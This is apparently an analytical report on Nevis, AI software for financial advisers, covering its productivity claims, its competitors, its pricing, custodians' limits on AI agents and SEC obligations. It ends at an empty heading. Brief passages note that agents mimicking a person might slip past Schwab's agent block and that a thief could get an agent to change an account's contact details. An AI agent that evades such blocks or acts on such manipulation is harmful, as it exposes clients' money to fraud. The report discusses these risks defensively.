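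Even the 6% to 12% estimate is less conservative than it looks. McKinsey assumes that only 30% to 40% of advisers adopt the tools. If the saving is an average over all advisers, adopters must save roughly 20% to 30% of their time, or 8 to 12 hours a week. McKinsey's *US wealth management in 2035* mentions potential savings of "up to 20 to 30 percent". Adoption may well exceed 40%, since notetakers alone had already passed that level in the T3 survey, but savings of 20% to 30% are unproven.

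### Where the saved hours would go

Software that saves advisers time eases a shortage only if they use that time to take on more clients. When robo-adviser technology freed up some of their time in the 2010s, many instead did deeper planning for their existing clients, according to *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech*.

Other advisers may work less. Kitces said on a podcast in May that he doesn't know many people who would relish six hours of client meetings every day, since some involve breaking bad news (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). An adviser near retirement with a full list of clients and a high income has even less reason to fill a free afternoon. The workers in the Copilot trial didn't take on more tasks either.

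Edward Jones' *More Human, Not Less* (2026), a survey of advisers by an advisory firm, found that 53% leaned towards seeing AI as an opportunity for "higher-value client work". That sounds more like better service for existing clients, though it could mean taking on new ones.

### Fewer support staff

The firm's other option is to keep the same clients and advisers and employ fewer office staff. Kitces and Henry-Moreland expect most of the savings from tools like Nevis to come from this reduction in office staff.

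The average RIA that serves individuals has eight employees. For a firm that size, their figure of 5% of revenue comes to about $210,000 a year, or two or three support jobs if each costs $70,000 to $100,000. It would be hard to cut that many jobs at once. A growing firm is more likely to leave its next vacancy unfilled, so fewer jobs would be advertised. RIAs have been planning to grow a lot. Schwab's benchmarking studies, cited in InvestmentNews' *Independence, technology are key to tackling talent drain, say industry leaders*, estimated that they needed to hire 70,000 new staff over five years, not counting replacements for people who leave.

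Large brokerages have been quicker to cut. InvestmentNews reported in June that chatbots were replacing back-office workers who transfer accounts when an adviser changes firms. The recruiter Jodie Papike blamed both AI and mergers for the job losses, and said advisers were waiting longer on hold and doubted the answers they got. If she is right, some of the work that firms save in the back office is coming back to advisers. (The article also cites a fall of 107,000 jobs in "financial activities" since May 2025, but that category includes banks and insurers, so it doesn't show much about advisers' offices.)

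Kitces argues that AI could make the shortage worse. Many advisers learn the business in junior office jobs, and a firm that automates those jobs may have nobody ready to take over when its senior people leave. If just one in nine of the Bureau's projected openings went unfilled for this reason, the loss would cancel out a 5% rise in productivity.

This is speculation so far, and filling in custodians' forms may not prepare someone to tell a couple they can't afford to retire. The current training doesn't work very well either. Cerulli put the failure rate among new advisers at about 72%. In its 2026 research, reported in PLANADVISER's *Adviser Recruitment, Development Gain Importance as Retirements Rise*, 67% of advisers complained that day-to-day training takes too much time. A senior adviser with a few free hours could spend them on a trainee. If the failure rate fell to 60%, the same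 number of recruits would produce 43% more advisers. That would probably reduce the shortage more than any notetaker would.

### Would cheaper advice reach people who can't afford it?

Swan told Boidock that his parents in Aberdeen did most of their own investing because an adviser cost too much. He wants Nevis to lower the cost of serving each client so that good advice can reach "millions of people who don't receive it today".

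Software that saves advisers time could let firms take on smaller clients. At the median adviser's wage of about $50 an hour, the 21 hours a typical team spends on a client each year cost around $1,060, before rent, software and marketing. The true figure is somewhat lower where lower-paid staff do part of the work. A client with $100,000 who pays 1% brings in $1,000, so the firm loses money. If software halved the hours, a client with $53,000 would cover the wages.

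But the firm could also give those hours to a client with $1 million, who pays $10,000. If advisers are as scarce as Nevis's pitch suggests, many such clients will be waiting, and they will get the hours first. FA Magazine (2025) argues that advisers already concentrate on clients with $1 million to $5 million, and that the real shortage is of advisers for people with less or more than that. Nevis doesn't appear to have named a customer that has lowered its fees or its minimum account size because of the software.

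The industry has tried to serve poorer clients with software before. The first robo-advisers, such as Betterment and Wealthfront, appeared around 2010 and used a short questionnaire to choose and manage a portfolio for a quarter of the usual fee or less. They found customers but gave no advice on anything else. In the mid-2010s, a second group sold similar software to advisers, promising to lower the cost of serving people with less money. This promise, which is very close to Swan's argument, didn't work out. Henry-Moreland and Kitces explain that the harder problem was finding enough of these clients, and that inefficiency wasn't why advisers had turned them away. A firm needs ten clients with $100,000 each to replace one with $1 million, and has to win each of them separately.

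Large, well-known companies didn't have that problem. Vanguard began offering software-managed portfolios with access to a human adviser in 2014, for 0.3% a year, and Schwab followed in 2017. Schwab later changed its price to $300 upfront and $30 a month. Cynthia Loh, a Schwab vice president, said then that the goal was to remove the barriers of cost and complexity, according to The Wealth Advisor. In December 2025 Schwab, now a shareholder in Nevis, disclosed that it would close the service in early 2026.

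The explanations for the closure have different implications for Nevis. Schwab's spokesperson told InvestmentNews (*As Schwab shutters hybrid robo*, 2025) that the company now had other ways to offer planning. David Goldstone, an analyst at Condor Capital, told The Daily Upside (*Schwab Scraps its Premium Robo Advisor Platform*) that the service didn't scale because Schwab had to hire more planners as it added clients. If that was the cause, Schwab needed software that lets each planner serve more people. But the fee of $360 a year would pay for only about seven hours of an adviser's time, with nothing left over, so the software would have had to save far more time than Nevis promises.

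Henry-Moreland and Kitces think the low price itself made the service worse. Clients got a few half-hour calls, often with a different adviser each time, while people who pay thousands of dollars a year want an adviser who knows them. Schwab's basic service, which has no human advice, has attracted more than $80 billion, which fits this explanation. But Vanguard still runs its version, so it's hard to be sure. Kitces was more hopeful in 2018, when he compared advisers to bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines made branches cheaper to run.

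### Could clients do without an adviser?

Swan's view that AI won't replace advisers rests largely on trust. "People don't want robots telling them how to manage their life savings," he told Boidock. Surveys mostly agree with him. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports an August 2026 Gallup study in which 79% of Americans had at least some confidence in financial advisers' expertise, and no more than 30% had any in AI. Almost 80% of the affluent households that McKinsey surveyed said they would pay an extra 0.5% a year or more for a human instead of using a digital service. (Edward Jones took part in the Gallup study, and what people tell a survey about fees isn't always what they pay.)

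The opposing case could hold even if no one fires an adviser, provided that people in their thirties get used to asking a chatbot and never hire one. Gallup found that, among Americans who sought financial guidance, about a quarter of Generation Z had used AI and 14% had used an adviser, compared with 7% and 55% of baby boomers. Other surveys find far more use of AI. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reported a TD Bank survey in which 77% of Generation Z and 72% of millennials said they used AI to make financial decisions. The gap is probably due partly to the questions, since asking a chatbot about a budget might count in one survey but not in the other.

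Young people also have less money, and many may hire an adviser once they inherit or have a complicated tax return. But the people who use AI most are often those whom advisers don't serve. In Gallup's study, 21% of financially stressed people who sought guidance had used AI, and 14% had used an adviser. For Swan's parents, a free chatbot might have been more realistic than a cheaper adviser.

The advice they would get is mixed. *One Size Fits None*, published in April 2026, found that leading models based their recommended investments mainly on how much risk the client claimed to tolerate, and gave little weight to age, income or when the client would need the money. A 30-year-old and a 64-year-old who retires next year might therefore get much the same portfolio if both called themselves "moderate". Neither would notice, because each answer looks sensible by itself. Letting the models search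 the web improved diversification but didn't solve the problem.

*AI Financial Advice* (2026) is more favorable. It found that the models' advice broadly followed life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and take risks as they age, but varied with the user's gender and financial literacy. In the pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people changed their investments substantially after getting AI advice. The changes mostly altered how much risk they took and did not reliably improve their returns for that risk.

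*AI Financial Advice* leaves open whether a human would have done better. These results also concern general chatbots, whose only information about a user is what that person types. Ignoring age or income would be much harder to excuse in a model connected to a client's accounts and tax returns. In McKinsey's scenario for 2035, firms built around such systems serve people of moderate wealth, while the best human advisers move on to richer clients.

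That would be compatible with Swan's prediction, since the advisers who buy Nevis would keep their jobs, but it would undermine the forecast of a shortage. If about 17 million of the 69 million relationships that McKinsey expects in 2034 went to AI, the remaining advisers could serve everyone else without needing to save any time.

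## Will firms pay for Nevis when rivals offer the same functions?

Many companies sell software that does advisory firms' paperwork, and most of what Nevis does is available elsewhere. The label "AI-native operating system" isn't distinctive either. InvestmentNews' *‘AI-native operating systems’ get buy-in from mega-RIAs* reported that Jump and a start-up called Avantos both used it to describe themselves when they announced new funding in the same week.

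### Where the rivals started

Jump and Zocks began as notetakers, competing with Nevis's original meeting product, and both have since moved towards the rest of Nevis's platform. Jump is testing account opening at Schwab and Fidelity. Zocks lets advisers search for, say, clients who have at least $500,000 held elsewhere and are due for a review this quarter, much like Nevis's search across a firm's systems. Zeplyn, another former notetaker, now sells workflows for onboarding and account opening, which Almazora reports connect to more than 30 adviser programs. The notetakers' big advantage is that many advisers already use them. The July issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* reports that providers such as Jump and Zocks have gained more than 40,000 adviser users in barely two years.

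CRM companies are also adding functions that overlap with Nevis's. Slant sells a CRM with workflows and agents, and in September it added forms that clients fill in online. The answers go straight into the client's record and can trigger tasks for staff. FinTurk, a similar start-up, uses data already in its CRM to fill in the custodian's account application. Together these features cover a good part of the account-opening sequence, and the September issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* notes that neither really needed AI. Older CRMs such as Wealthbox and Salesforce have built their own notetakers.

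Hamachi and JIFFYAI are closest to Nevis in design, because they also run on top of programs the firm already owns. Tandems is a partial match, because its new assistant, Hamilton, prepares meetings, writes plans, opens accounts and moves assets, but inside Tandems's own platform. Tandems says Hamilton can handle up to 80% of an adviser's daily tasks. Like Nevis's ten-hour figure, this is a maximum and doesn't show the typical result.

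The established platforms have more customers than any of these. Orion, which owns the most widely used CRM and a portfolio system, passed $6 trillion in assets under administration in July (Rogers, 2026, *Orion hits asset milestone, ramps up Denali AI capabilities*). A week later it released an update aimed at delays in opening accounts (Almazora, 2026, *Orion, RFG moves take aim at onboarding and transition speed*). Orion's Denali AI is meant to be the one screen from which an adviser runs everything. Advisor360, whose equivalent is called Wealth OS, serves more than 10,000 advisers.

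Another rival is Hazel, which the custodian Altruist bought as a notetaker and turned into a tax planning tool. In September Altruist added an agent that drafts a full financial plan, covering retirement, investments, cash flow, estate, tax and insurance. The company says the agent does this "in minutes", according to dwealth.news' *AI & Finance* (2026). Hazel was too new for the T3 survey's list of products, but enough advisers wrote it in to place it among the most used for both tax planning and notes, according to dwealth.news' *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 3/17/26)* (2026). Its future is uncertain because Vanguard, which is buying Altruist for a reported $4.6 billion, may not want to be in the software business.

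So Nevis has no function to itself. It has to do the same jobs better, or do them at firms where the others can't.

### Claude for Financial Advisors

Anthropic is the rival that most worries the trade, because it makes the models that much of this software runs on. In February 2026 it released add-ons for wealth management and signed up Orion and the brokerage LPL, as InvestmentNews' *LPL, Orion add Anthropic's new AI for advisors* (2026) reported. In May it published ten agent templates for financial tasks, from pitch decks to compliance screening. Two executives quoted in InvestmentNews' *As Anthropic deepens its push into finance, RIA execs draw lines* (2026) thought those tasks were the easy part. Anthropic released Claude for Financial Advisors in September.

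It is an add-on to the ordinary Claude chat window. It has eight "skills" (prepared workflows) and eleven "connectors", which move data to and from other programs. One skill writes a brief and agenda before a client meeting, another checks marketing material against the SEC's rules, and another measures how far a portfolio has drifted from its targets. Before the couple's annual review, the adviser would type a short command, and Claude would fetch investment performance from Tamarac, retirement projections from MoneyGuidePro and last year's notes from Zocks, then write the agenda. This would solve the swivel chair problem for that one task without the firm buying a hub.

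Claude is still limited by the systems it connects to. InvestmentNews lists connectors for Addepar, BlackRock, Black Diamond, Tamarac, iCapital, MoneyGuidePro, Orion, Vanguard, Wealthbox, Wealth.com and Zocks. The list doesn't name eMoney, Fidelity or Redtail, though it includes Redtail's owner, Orion. Schwab announced in September that it was integrating Claude, but its custodial data feed still wasn't live in early November. Claude is therefore of little use so far to a firm that wants to open accounts. It overlaps with Nevis mainly in preparing for meetings and following up on them.

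Price is the other difference. Steinberg estimates that a ten-adviser firm would pay $8,400 to $14,400 a year in licences, or $70 to $120 a month for each adviser, which is ordinary for this market. PreciseFP's forms cost $89 a month, and many extra tools cost $99 or more. But the licence covers only a certain amount of use, after which the firm pays by the token, the small unit of text that model makers use to measure work. An agent that reads a client's whole file and fills in three applications uses many more tokens than answering a question about one balance does.

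Most adviser software is sold for a flat fee, even though its makers pay for their models by use. This works because light users subsidise heavy ones. Suppose a vendor charges ten advisers $100 a month each, and nine of them use $10 worth of model time while the tenth uses $200. The vendor takes in $1,000 and pays out $290. If agents become useful enough that everyone works like the tenth adviser, it still takes in $1,000 but pays out $2,000. A vendor with flat prices could therefore be hurt if its agents succeed at doing whole tasks. Nevis doesn't publish its prices, so its exposure to this risk is unknown. Small firms dislike surprise bills, so a vendor that can keep its fee flat offers them something Anthropic doesn't.

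### Buying from a rival

Nevis's meeting features ran on Claude when Anthropic published its customer story about Nevis, so Nevis has probably been paying Anthropic, which now sells some of the same functions to the same advisers. If the model work for one adviser cost $60 a month at Anthropic's prices, a firm using Claude directly would pay roughly that. Nevis would pay it too, perhaps with a volume discount, but it also has to pay 70 staff, so it might charge $200. For the extra $140, the firm would need something it can't get from Claude's chat window, such as a working connection to Fidelity or a set of approvals that an operations manager trusts.

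Nevis could switch to a model from OpenAI or Google, and Tandems already sends each task to whichever of several companies' models suits it best. That limits how much any one supplier can charge, though it offers less protection if OpenAI decides to sell to advisers as well. Anthropic also has a reason to keep vendors like Nevis in business, since it earns money whenever their agents do anything. Peter Nolan, who runs Anthropic's asset and wealth management business, described the February add-ons as "building blocks" and said of the firms using them, "They own what they build", according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic bets big on wealth management with new AI tools*.

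The greater threat to Nevis may be that advisory firms build their own tools. Large firms are its best customers, and they also have the most money to build. Mercer and Mariner have each put millions into their own technology. Even Claro Advisors, a Boston firm with only about $1.5 billion in client assets, has built an assistant called Claire. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI programs to other software, is also making connections easier to build. Orion is extending MCP access to more than 500 partners. Milemarker, which gathers a firm's data into one store, now lets the firm plug in any AI assistant. As more programs adopt the standard, a firm has to pay others less to read data from those programs. Permission to make changes, which account opening needs, is harder to get.

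### Focus buys both

Focus Financial Partners shows how the choice looks from the buyer's side. It began giving Jump to 800 advisers in January 2026, after the pilot, and nine months later it named Nevis its AI platform for Focus Partners Wealth and its other business units. By then Jump had been building account opening since at least July. Focus therefore had a supplier it knew, working on the very function it wanted, and it still went to Nevis. This is probably the best evidence that Nevis was ahead in the back office at that point. (Jump's version was still in a limited test.)

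Swan and Focus describe the deal differently. Swan wrote on LinkedIn that every Focus adviser would work from Nevis as "a single AI operating system". Ferri, Focus's chief operating officer, told Cohen that the firm gives its people "a set of approved tools", that the tools they use today aren't changing, and that Focus will look at how everything fits together as its work with Nevis develops. When asked about Jump and Claude, he didn't say that Focus would drop either, so its advisers could soon have three programs that can prepare for the same meeting.

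Steinberg thinks overlap like this can be wasteful. "When two vendors start claiming the same workflow, you're not buying capability anymore," he told Cohen. He advises listing every AI tool beside the workflow it handles and dropping one wherever two handle the same workflow. But he sees a sensible division at Focus, with Jump used in meetings and Nevis in the back office. Coulter is more relaxed about running both for a while, because Focus consists of hundreds of acquired firms and was never going to have uniform software. But he says somebody must eventually decide which program opens accounts. Joel Bruckenstein, a technology consultant who publishes the T3 Technology Hub, gives two reasons for a second vendor. One may have a finished product while the other is still building, and one may have a deeper connection to a particular custodian or insurer.

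All three would accept two vendors today, and Steinberg and Coulter both expect the overlap to become a problem. They leave open which vendor a firm would keep if it cut back to one. Focus could drop Nevis if Jump's account opening turns out to be good, or it could drop Jump if Nevis's notes are good enough and put the saving towards Nevis. Merit Financial Advisors is in a similar position, since it uses both Jump and Advisor360, and each wants to be the operating system.

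### One more program to buy

Henry-Moreland and Kitces made the most direct case against Nevis three weeks after the funding announcement. They accept that the product is useful, but in InvestmentNews they question whether enough firms will buy a separate hub, since it would address the problem of having too many programs by adding "yet *another* piece of software". They argue that more companies now compete to be the adviser's main screen because AI has made new features quicker to build. The summary in the November issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* adds that Jump and Hazel have a substantial head start in adoption, so it could be hard for Nevis to grow enough to earn its investors an adequate return.

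The complaint is that Nevis adds another login and another bill. The login is the weaker objection, because if Nevis works as described, staff will rarely need to open the other programs. The bill is harder to answer, because a firm that adds Nevis to its CRM, planning software and portfolio system still pays for all three.

Nevis could be expensive for a small firm. The average RIA that serves individuals would spend roughly $85,000 to $212,000 a year on technology, based on the usual 2% to 5% of revenue. If it has three advisers and Nevis charges $10,000 for each, the higher of the two prices assumed earlier, the $30,000 bill would take 14% to 35% of that budget. If a support job costs $70,000 to $100,000 a year, Nevis would have to save 12 to 17 hours of staff time a week to pay for itself. Claude licences for the same three advisers would cost at most $4,320, which the firm would recover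 by saving two or three hours a week. A firm that opens only one or two accounts a week would struggle to save 12 hours.

The same reasoning gives a rough size for the whole market. RIAs manage about $13.8 trillion for individual investors, according to the September issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech*. At a 1% fee, they would collect $138 billion and spend $2.8 billion to $6.9 billion of it on technology. The share of that spending a hub could win is unknown, so the table uses three values. The last column compares each result with the $250 million in yearly revenue that the investors would need for a fivefold gain.

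| Share of technology budgets spent on hubs | Yearly revenue for all hub sellers | Share Nevis would need to reach $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $138–345 million | 72–181% |
| 10% | $276–690 million | 36–91% |
| 20% | $552 million–1.4 billion | 18–45% |

With this many competitors, a third of the market would be a remarkable result, and only the bottom row and the best case of the middle row come close to it. The table leaves out banks, insurers and brokerages, which Nevis could also sell to, and any money that firms move from wages to software. But it overstates the market by assuming that every firm charges a full 1%. On balance, the table supports Henry-Moreland and Kitces. Nevis could become a good business by selling only to RIAs out of their technology budgets, but probably not as large a one as its investors hope for.

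Wove's failure also supports their view. BNY launched Wove as an all-in-one platform, though one of its executives had mocked the idea of controlling the adviser's desktop, and Pershing has now closed it after three years. In InvestmentNews' *Pershing winds down Wove after failing to gain adoption* (2026), Henry-Moreland and Kitces partly blame its attempt to be portfolio system, CRM and planning software for everybody at once, whereas Altruist began with less and grew. Nevis also started small, with one function, so the comparison isn't entirely bad for it.

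When all-in-one programs fail, it is usually because a firm must move its data and habits out of several programs at once. Nevis avoids this problem because it sits on top of the software a firm already uses. The July issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* found that only 3% to 5% of advisers plan to change their software in any given category in a given year, which makes a new CRM very hard to sell. Notetakers grew so fast partly because firms could add them without giving anything up. But unlike notetakers, which had no incumbents to compete with, Nevis has many, and slow switching gives them time to copy whatever works.

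### What a connection costs

A layer depends on other companies' data, which is a weakness that an all-in-one program doesn't have. In October 2026 Orion introduced a fee for vendors that reach client data through its portfolio system or Redtail. *Advisor360 CEO pushes back on Orion’s new data access fees for vendors* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the fee ranges from $24,000 to $240,000 a year, and that most vendors who spoke to the consultant Craig Iskowitz had received quotes at the top of that range. One agreement covers every advisory firm that the vendor serves through Orion.

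Orion says the money from its new integration fees will support better connections. InvestmentNews' *Orion announces new integration fees for vendors* (2026) is more sceptical, because Orion could have raised its own subscription prices instead. It sees Orion as using its leverage over vendors that depend on its data. These vendors can absorb the fee, pass it on to advisers or disconnect.

It isn't public whether Nevis has to pay Orion's $240,000 fee, but it could afford to, since the fee is about a third of 1% of the $70 million it has just raised. The fee doesn't grow with each new customer, so it is less of a burden for large vendors. A vendor serving 5,000 advisers would pay $48 per adviser, while one serving 200 would pay $1,200, which is more than some tools cost for a year. The fee may therefore drive out some of Nevis's smaller rivals, but it doesn't hurt one competitor, Orion's own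 Denali AI.

Such a fee would matter more if every platform charged one. Ten would cost Nevis $2.4 million a year, nearly 30% of its revenue if that revenue is about $8.3 million, the low estimate that best fitted the evidence.

Milind Mehere, who runs Advisor360, doubts that the fee will last. "Data capture is free," he told Cohen, because an adviser can send the client a link from Plaid or Yodlee, services that collect account data with the client's consent. But these services can supply only balances, not the firm's own notes and tasks in Redtail, and JPMorgan Chase has begun charging them for access too. Advisor360's own user licence forbids using the company's resources "in connection with any artificial intelligence input or output services". Read literally, that would stop a firm from running Nevis on top of Advisor360 unless the two companies made a deal.

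### Who would still pay

Nevis's supporters can give three answers to this, some likely to hold longer than others. The first is that Nevis delivered early. That was true at Focus in October, but Steinberg thinks a company like Jump can add products "overnight" with AI coding tools, so Nevis's lead may be only a few months. Dave Breslin of GC Wealth, a customer, praised Nevis for its "completeness" in the Business Wire release of December 2025, but most of the product was still about meetings then, and rivals now offer similar breadth.

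Deeper connections to custodians should give Nevis a longer-lasting advantage, since each one takes the custodian's cooperation as well as code. Schwab's investment should help Nevis build them, within the limits that custodians set for any outside software, but it doesn't give Nevis exclusive access. Jump is testing at the same two custodians, and Tandems has built-in connections to both and to Pershing.

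Large firms with mixed systems have the strongest reason to pay for Nevis. A firm that has bought dozens of others may have several CRMs, two or more custodians and staff who each know only their own part of the business. Replacing those systems would take years, and none of the platform companies can cover them all from inside its own product. A neutral layer that works across them is worth paying for, and the cost per adviser matters less when the alternative is a migration. Nevis's current customers fit this description, though firms of that size can also bargain hard or build their own software.

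Firms like Focus will probably pay for Nevis, at least until they decide which of their overlapping tools to keep. A small RIA with one custodian and one CRM has much less reason to pay and would do better to wait, because its existing software is likely to add most of the features it wants.

### How many will be left

Nevis's funding alone won't decide whether it beats its rivals. Jump's last round, at $80 million, was slightly larger. dwealth.news' *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 2/24/26)* (2026) announced a $25 million Series A for Avantos, raised around the same time as Jump's round. Investors have put even more into advisory firms that build software for their own use, with $100 million for Savvy Wealth and $150 million for Farther, because an advisory firm can earn more from each client than its software vendors do. Of the $10,000 a year that a household with $1 million pays, the firm may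 keep $3,000 as profit, while all its software vendors together share perhaps $500. Wavvest, which sells an operating system much like Nevis's, has responded by starting its own RIA. Nevis has shown no sign of doing the same, which would put it in awkward competition with its customers.

Coulter expects "massive consolidation". After many of the demonstrations he saw in the past year, he thought the company presenting would fail because a custodian or larger vendor would add the same feature. Steinberg predicts that within three years most firms will run two or three AI platforms, tied to their custodian and their CRM. He says separate tools will survive only if they become infrastructure or an infrastructure company buys them.

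Schwab, as a custodian and a shareholder, would be an obvious buyer for Nevis. But Nevis is useful to large firms because it works across custodians, and a sale to Schwab could damage that. Focus Partners Wealth keeps client assets at both Schwab and Fidelity, and it might not want Schwab to own the program its staff use to open accounts at Fidelity.

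## What may the agents do with clients' money and data, and who answers for mistakes?

On 15 October 2026 Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told investors that the company was blocking AI agents that tried to log in to clients' accounts. On 26 October Nevis, which makes AI agents, named Schwab as a new shareholder. Both decisions, though they seem at odds, rest on Schwab's power as a custodian. Because a custodian holds the money, it decides which software can see an account, change it or withdraw money from it.

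### Schwab's block

The agents Wurster had in mind are consumer products such as Muse, which Meta unveiled in September. A client gives the agent a username and password, and the agent logs in and acts as the client. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, quotes Wurster telling advisers that Schwab might see a particular agent try this "30, 40, 50 times" a week. That is very few for a company with tens of millions of accounts, and Wurster took it as a sign that clients don't much want to hand over their passwords. (It counts only the agents Schwab recognises, though. One that clicks and types like a person might get through.)

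Wurster's main reason was liability. He told Bloomberg, in an interview summarised in 金融界's *划清界限* (2026), that neither the bank nor the client controls these agents, so nobody can say who is responsible when one makes a mistake. Schwab also has a commercial reason, as its shares had fallen more than 6% in a single session over fear of Muse.

JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America have imposed similar limits. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the banks let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. Robinhood, by contrast, has since May let customers connect agents that trade shares and make card purchases without asking the customer to approve each transaction.

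Schwab does allow some AI access. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a small trial in which traders connect one AI model through the Model Context Protocol, with Schwab handling the login. Wurster told investors that some clients already trade through language models, but that none of these models may move money. Allowing trades but not transfers is sensible, because a bad trade can lose a lot but whatever is left stays in the client's account, while money transferred to a thief's bank may be gone within hours.

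Unlike Muse, Nevis connects on behalf of an advisory firm that the client has hired and that has its own agreement with Schwab. If an agent makes a mistake, there is an RIA with a legal duty to the client, and Schwab knows which firm it is. That answers much of Wurster's objection, so the two October decisions are more consistent than they look.

### Four kinds of permission

Lisa Salvi, who runs consulting and education for Schwab's advisory clients, said firms should find out early whether an agent can read, write or delete data (Burton, 2026, *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails*). For work at a custodian, it helps to separate permission to fill in a form from permission to send it, because filling it in is much less dangerous.

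| Action | What can go wrong | What Schwab allows outside AI to do | Nevis at Schwab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read balances and application status | Data leaks | Yes, by approved routes | Almost certainly yes |
| Prepare a form | An error that a person can still catch | Yes, for at least one rival | Yes |
| Submit the form | The error becomes the client's instruction | Unclear | Probably only after a person approves |
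| Move money | The money may not come back | No | No |

The second row relies partly on Finovate, which reported in August that Zeplyn's agents can gather a client's details from meetings, emails and the CRM and start Schwab's digital account opening. *AI account opening is Jump's next push beyond advisor notetaking* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that Jump's test goes further, completing the application while the client is still in the meeting. Neither Schwab nor Nevis appears to have published a list of what Nevis's agents may do.

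InvestmentNews has described stricter limits. According to a summary alongside its article *Schwab joins Fidelity in credential-sharing crackdown; Pontera escalates Fidelity blame* (2025), Nevis wants agents that move money and act on accounts, while Schwab's limits for AI "remain read-only—for now". If that applied to everything, Nevis couldn't open accounts at Schwab. Most likely, "read-only" refers to what AI may do in existing accounts, and applications for new accounts go through a separate channel, with a person approving them. Claude, by contrast, can only read data through its connection to Schwab.

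The limits may not last. Once Schwab opens its planned direct connections for money movements, it will have to decide whether to accept instructions that agents send without an employee looking at them first.

Some changes that seem clerical belong near the bottom of the table. If a thief gets an agent to replace the phone number on an account, no money moves, but the custodian's next security call will go to the thief. Changing an email address or a linked bank account carries a similar risk. A firm that lets an agent "update contact details" may have given the agent more power than the firm intended.

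### Why Schwab invested

Jon Beatty, who heads Schwab's business with advisers, said in a statement quoted by Almazora that the company's investment would help advisers work more efficiently, "increase their capacity and ultimately serve more investors". His explanation is self-interested but believable, because a custodian earns more when its advisers bring in more assets.

A rough calculation supports his view. If Schwab put in $20 million of the $70 million and Nevis's value rose fivefold, Schwab would make a one-time gain of $80 million before any dilution, compared with annual revenue of more than $20 billion. Advisers keep more than $4 trillion at Schwab. If better software helped them bring in 1% more, they would add $40 billion, and if Schwab earned 0.1% on those assets, it would make an extra $40 million every year.

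The stake could also help Schwab in ways that Beatty didn't mention. Nevis depends on permissions that Schwab grants, so Schwab can raise the value of its stake in Nevis by granting them to Nevis first. Schwab may also hear about Nevis's plans before other custodians do. And if advisers came to use Nevis to choose where to open accounts, Nevis could steer some of them towards Schwab. Moving 1% of the $700 billion on the platform would bring Schwab $7 billion in assets, or about $7 million a year at the same rate, which is less than the gain Beatty described. There is no sign that Nevis has done this, and it would be foolish for a company that markets itself as neutral.

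Salvi told Burton that firms mostly shouldn't start by giving agents client data, and suggested marketing content as a safer place to begin. That advice fits awkwardly with the investment, because Nevis's agents can hardly do anything without client data.

Fidelity and Pershing now have to decide how much access to give Nevis, which their competitor Schwab partly owns. They could limit access, but that would annoy their own advisers, who would see accounts open faster at Schwab. They could also build or back a rival hub, or give Nevis the same access as everyone else and rely on a contract to keep their data from Schwab. A minority shareholder has no automatic right to see a company's customer data, but a custodian or an RIA with assets at Fidelity would be wise to get a written promise that Nevis won't share its data with Schwab.

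Custodians' security rules have already led to one dispute over whether they also serve to hurt competitors. In 2025 Fidelity cut off vendors that logged in with customers' passwords to let outside advisers manage workplace pensions. One of them, Pontera, called this "anticompetitive", and Fidelity replied that the charge had no merit. Henry-Moreland told InvestmentNews that such tools collect far more information than they need, but also that the custodians hadn't distinguished between careful vendors and bad ones. The security concern was real, but the cutoff also harmed advisers who relied on the tools. Agents will probably raise real security concerns too, and blocking them will probably harm the advisers who rely on them.

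### What the law requires of the firm

Nevis sells software, so the SEC's rules for advisers bind its customers rather than Nevis. A registered investment adviser (RIA) that hands a task to a vendor still owes its clients the same duty.

The firm's fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 includes basing advice on a reasonable understanding of the client's situation. An adviser who passes on an agent's retirement plan without checking the salary and retirement age would struggle to meet that standard. Schwab's credit towards Claude could create a conflict of interest because firms get it through their relationship with a custodian, and they normally have to tell clients about such benefits.

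Supervision of vendors falls under a more general rule. It requires every SEC-registered firm to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, review them every year and name a chief compliance officer. In October 2022 the SEC proposed a rule specifically on vendors, which would have made advisers investigate them before hiring them for important functions and monitor them afterwards, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. A firm therefore has no official checklist for assessing a company like Nevis, but it could still violate the general rule if it never asks how the software works.

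Record-keeping rules require firms to keep certain documents for five years, including written communications about the advice they give and orders to buy, sell or move a client's assets. An email that an agent drafts and an adviser sends clearly counts if it contains advice. It is less clear whether raw meeting transcripts count, and firms differ on whether to keep them. Keeping them means holding more sensitive data, but it also preserves evidence of what the client asked for.

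Under the SEC's custody rule, a firm that can withdraw a client's money for anything beyond its own fee generally has to hire an independent accountant for a surprise check each year, though there are exceptions for some standing instructions. An RIA should therefore make sure that an agent's login doesn't include withdrawal powers that the firm has deliberately avoided.

The privacy rule, Regulation S-P, matters most for a product that copies client records into a shared store. In *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, Hunter (2026) notes that the SEC's 2024 additions to the rule's breach-response requirements took effect in December 2025 for larger firms and June 2026 for smaller ones. A firm must notify affected clients as soon as practicable, and within 30 days of learning that someone has probably accessed their sensitive information. It can skip this notice only if it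 investigates and concludes that serious harm or inconvenience is unlikely. It must also make sure its vendors report a breach to it within 72 hours.

If Nevis discovered a breach at nine on a Monday morning, the RIA would have to hear by nine on Thursday and its clients within 30 days after that, so a client could wait 33 days. The 72-hour limit applies to companies that serve the RIA directly. If the breach happened at one of Nevis's suppliers, such as the company that runs the language model, Nevis's 72 hours would start only when the supplier told it. A careful RIA would ask Nevis to put a notification deadline in its supplier contracts too.

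The SEC's marketing rule bars an RIA from making material claims in its advertising that it can't back up if the SEC asks. So a firm that writes "our AI gives your adviser ten more hours a week for you" on its website needs its own evidence, and Nevis's "up to 10 hours" claim wouldn't be enough. In March 2024 two advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

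### "Super intelligence" on the examiners' list

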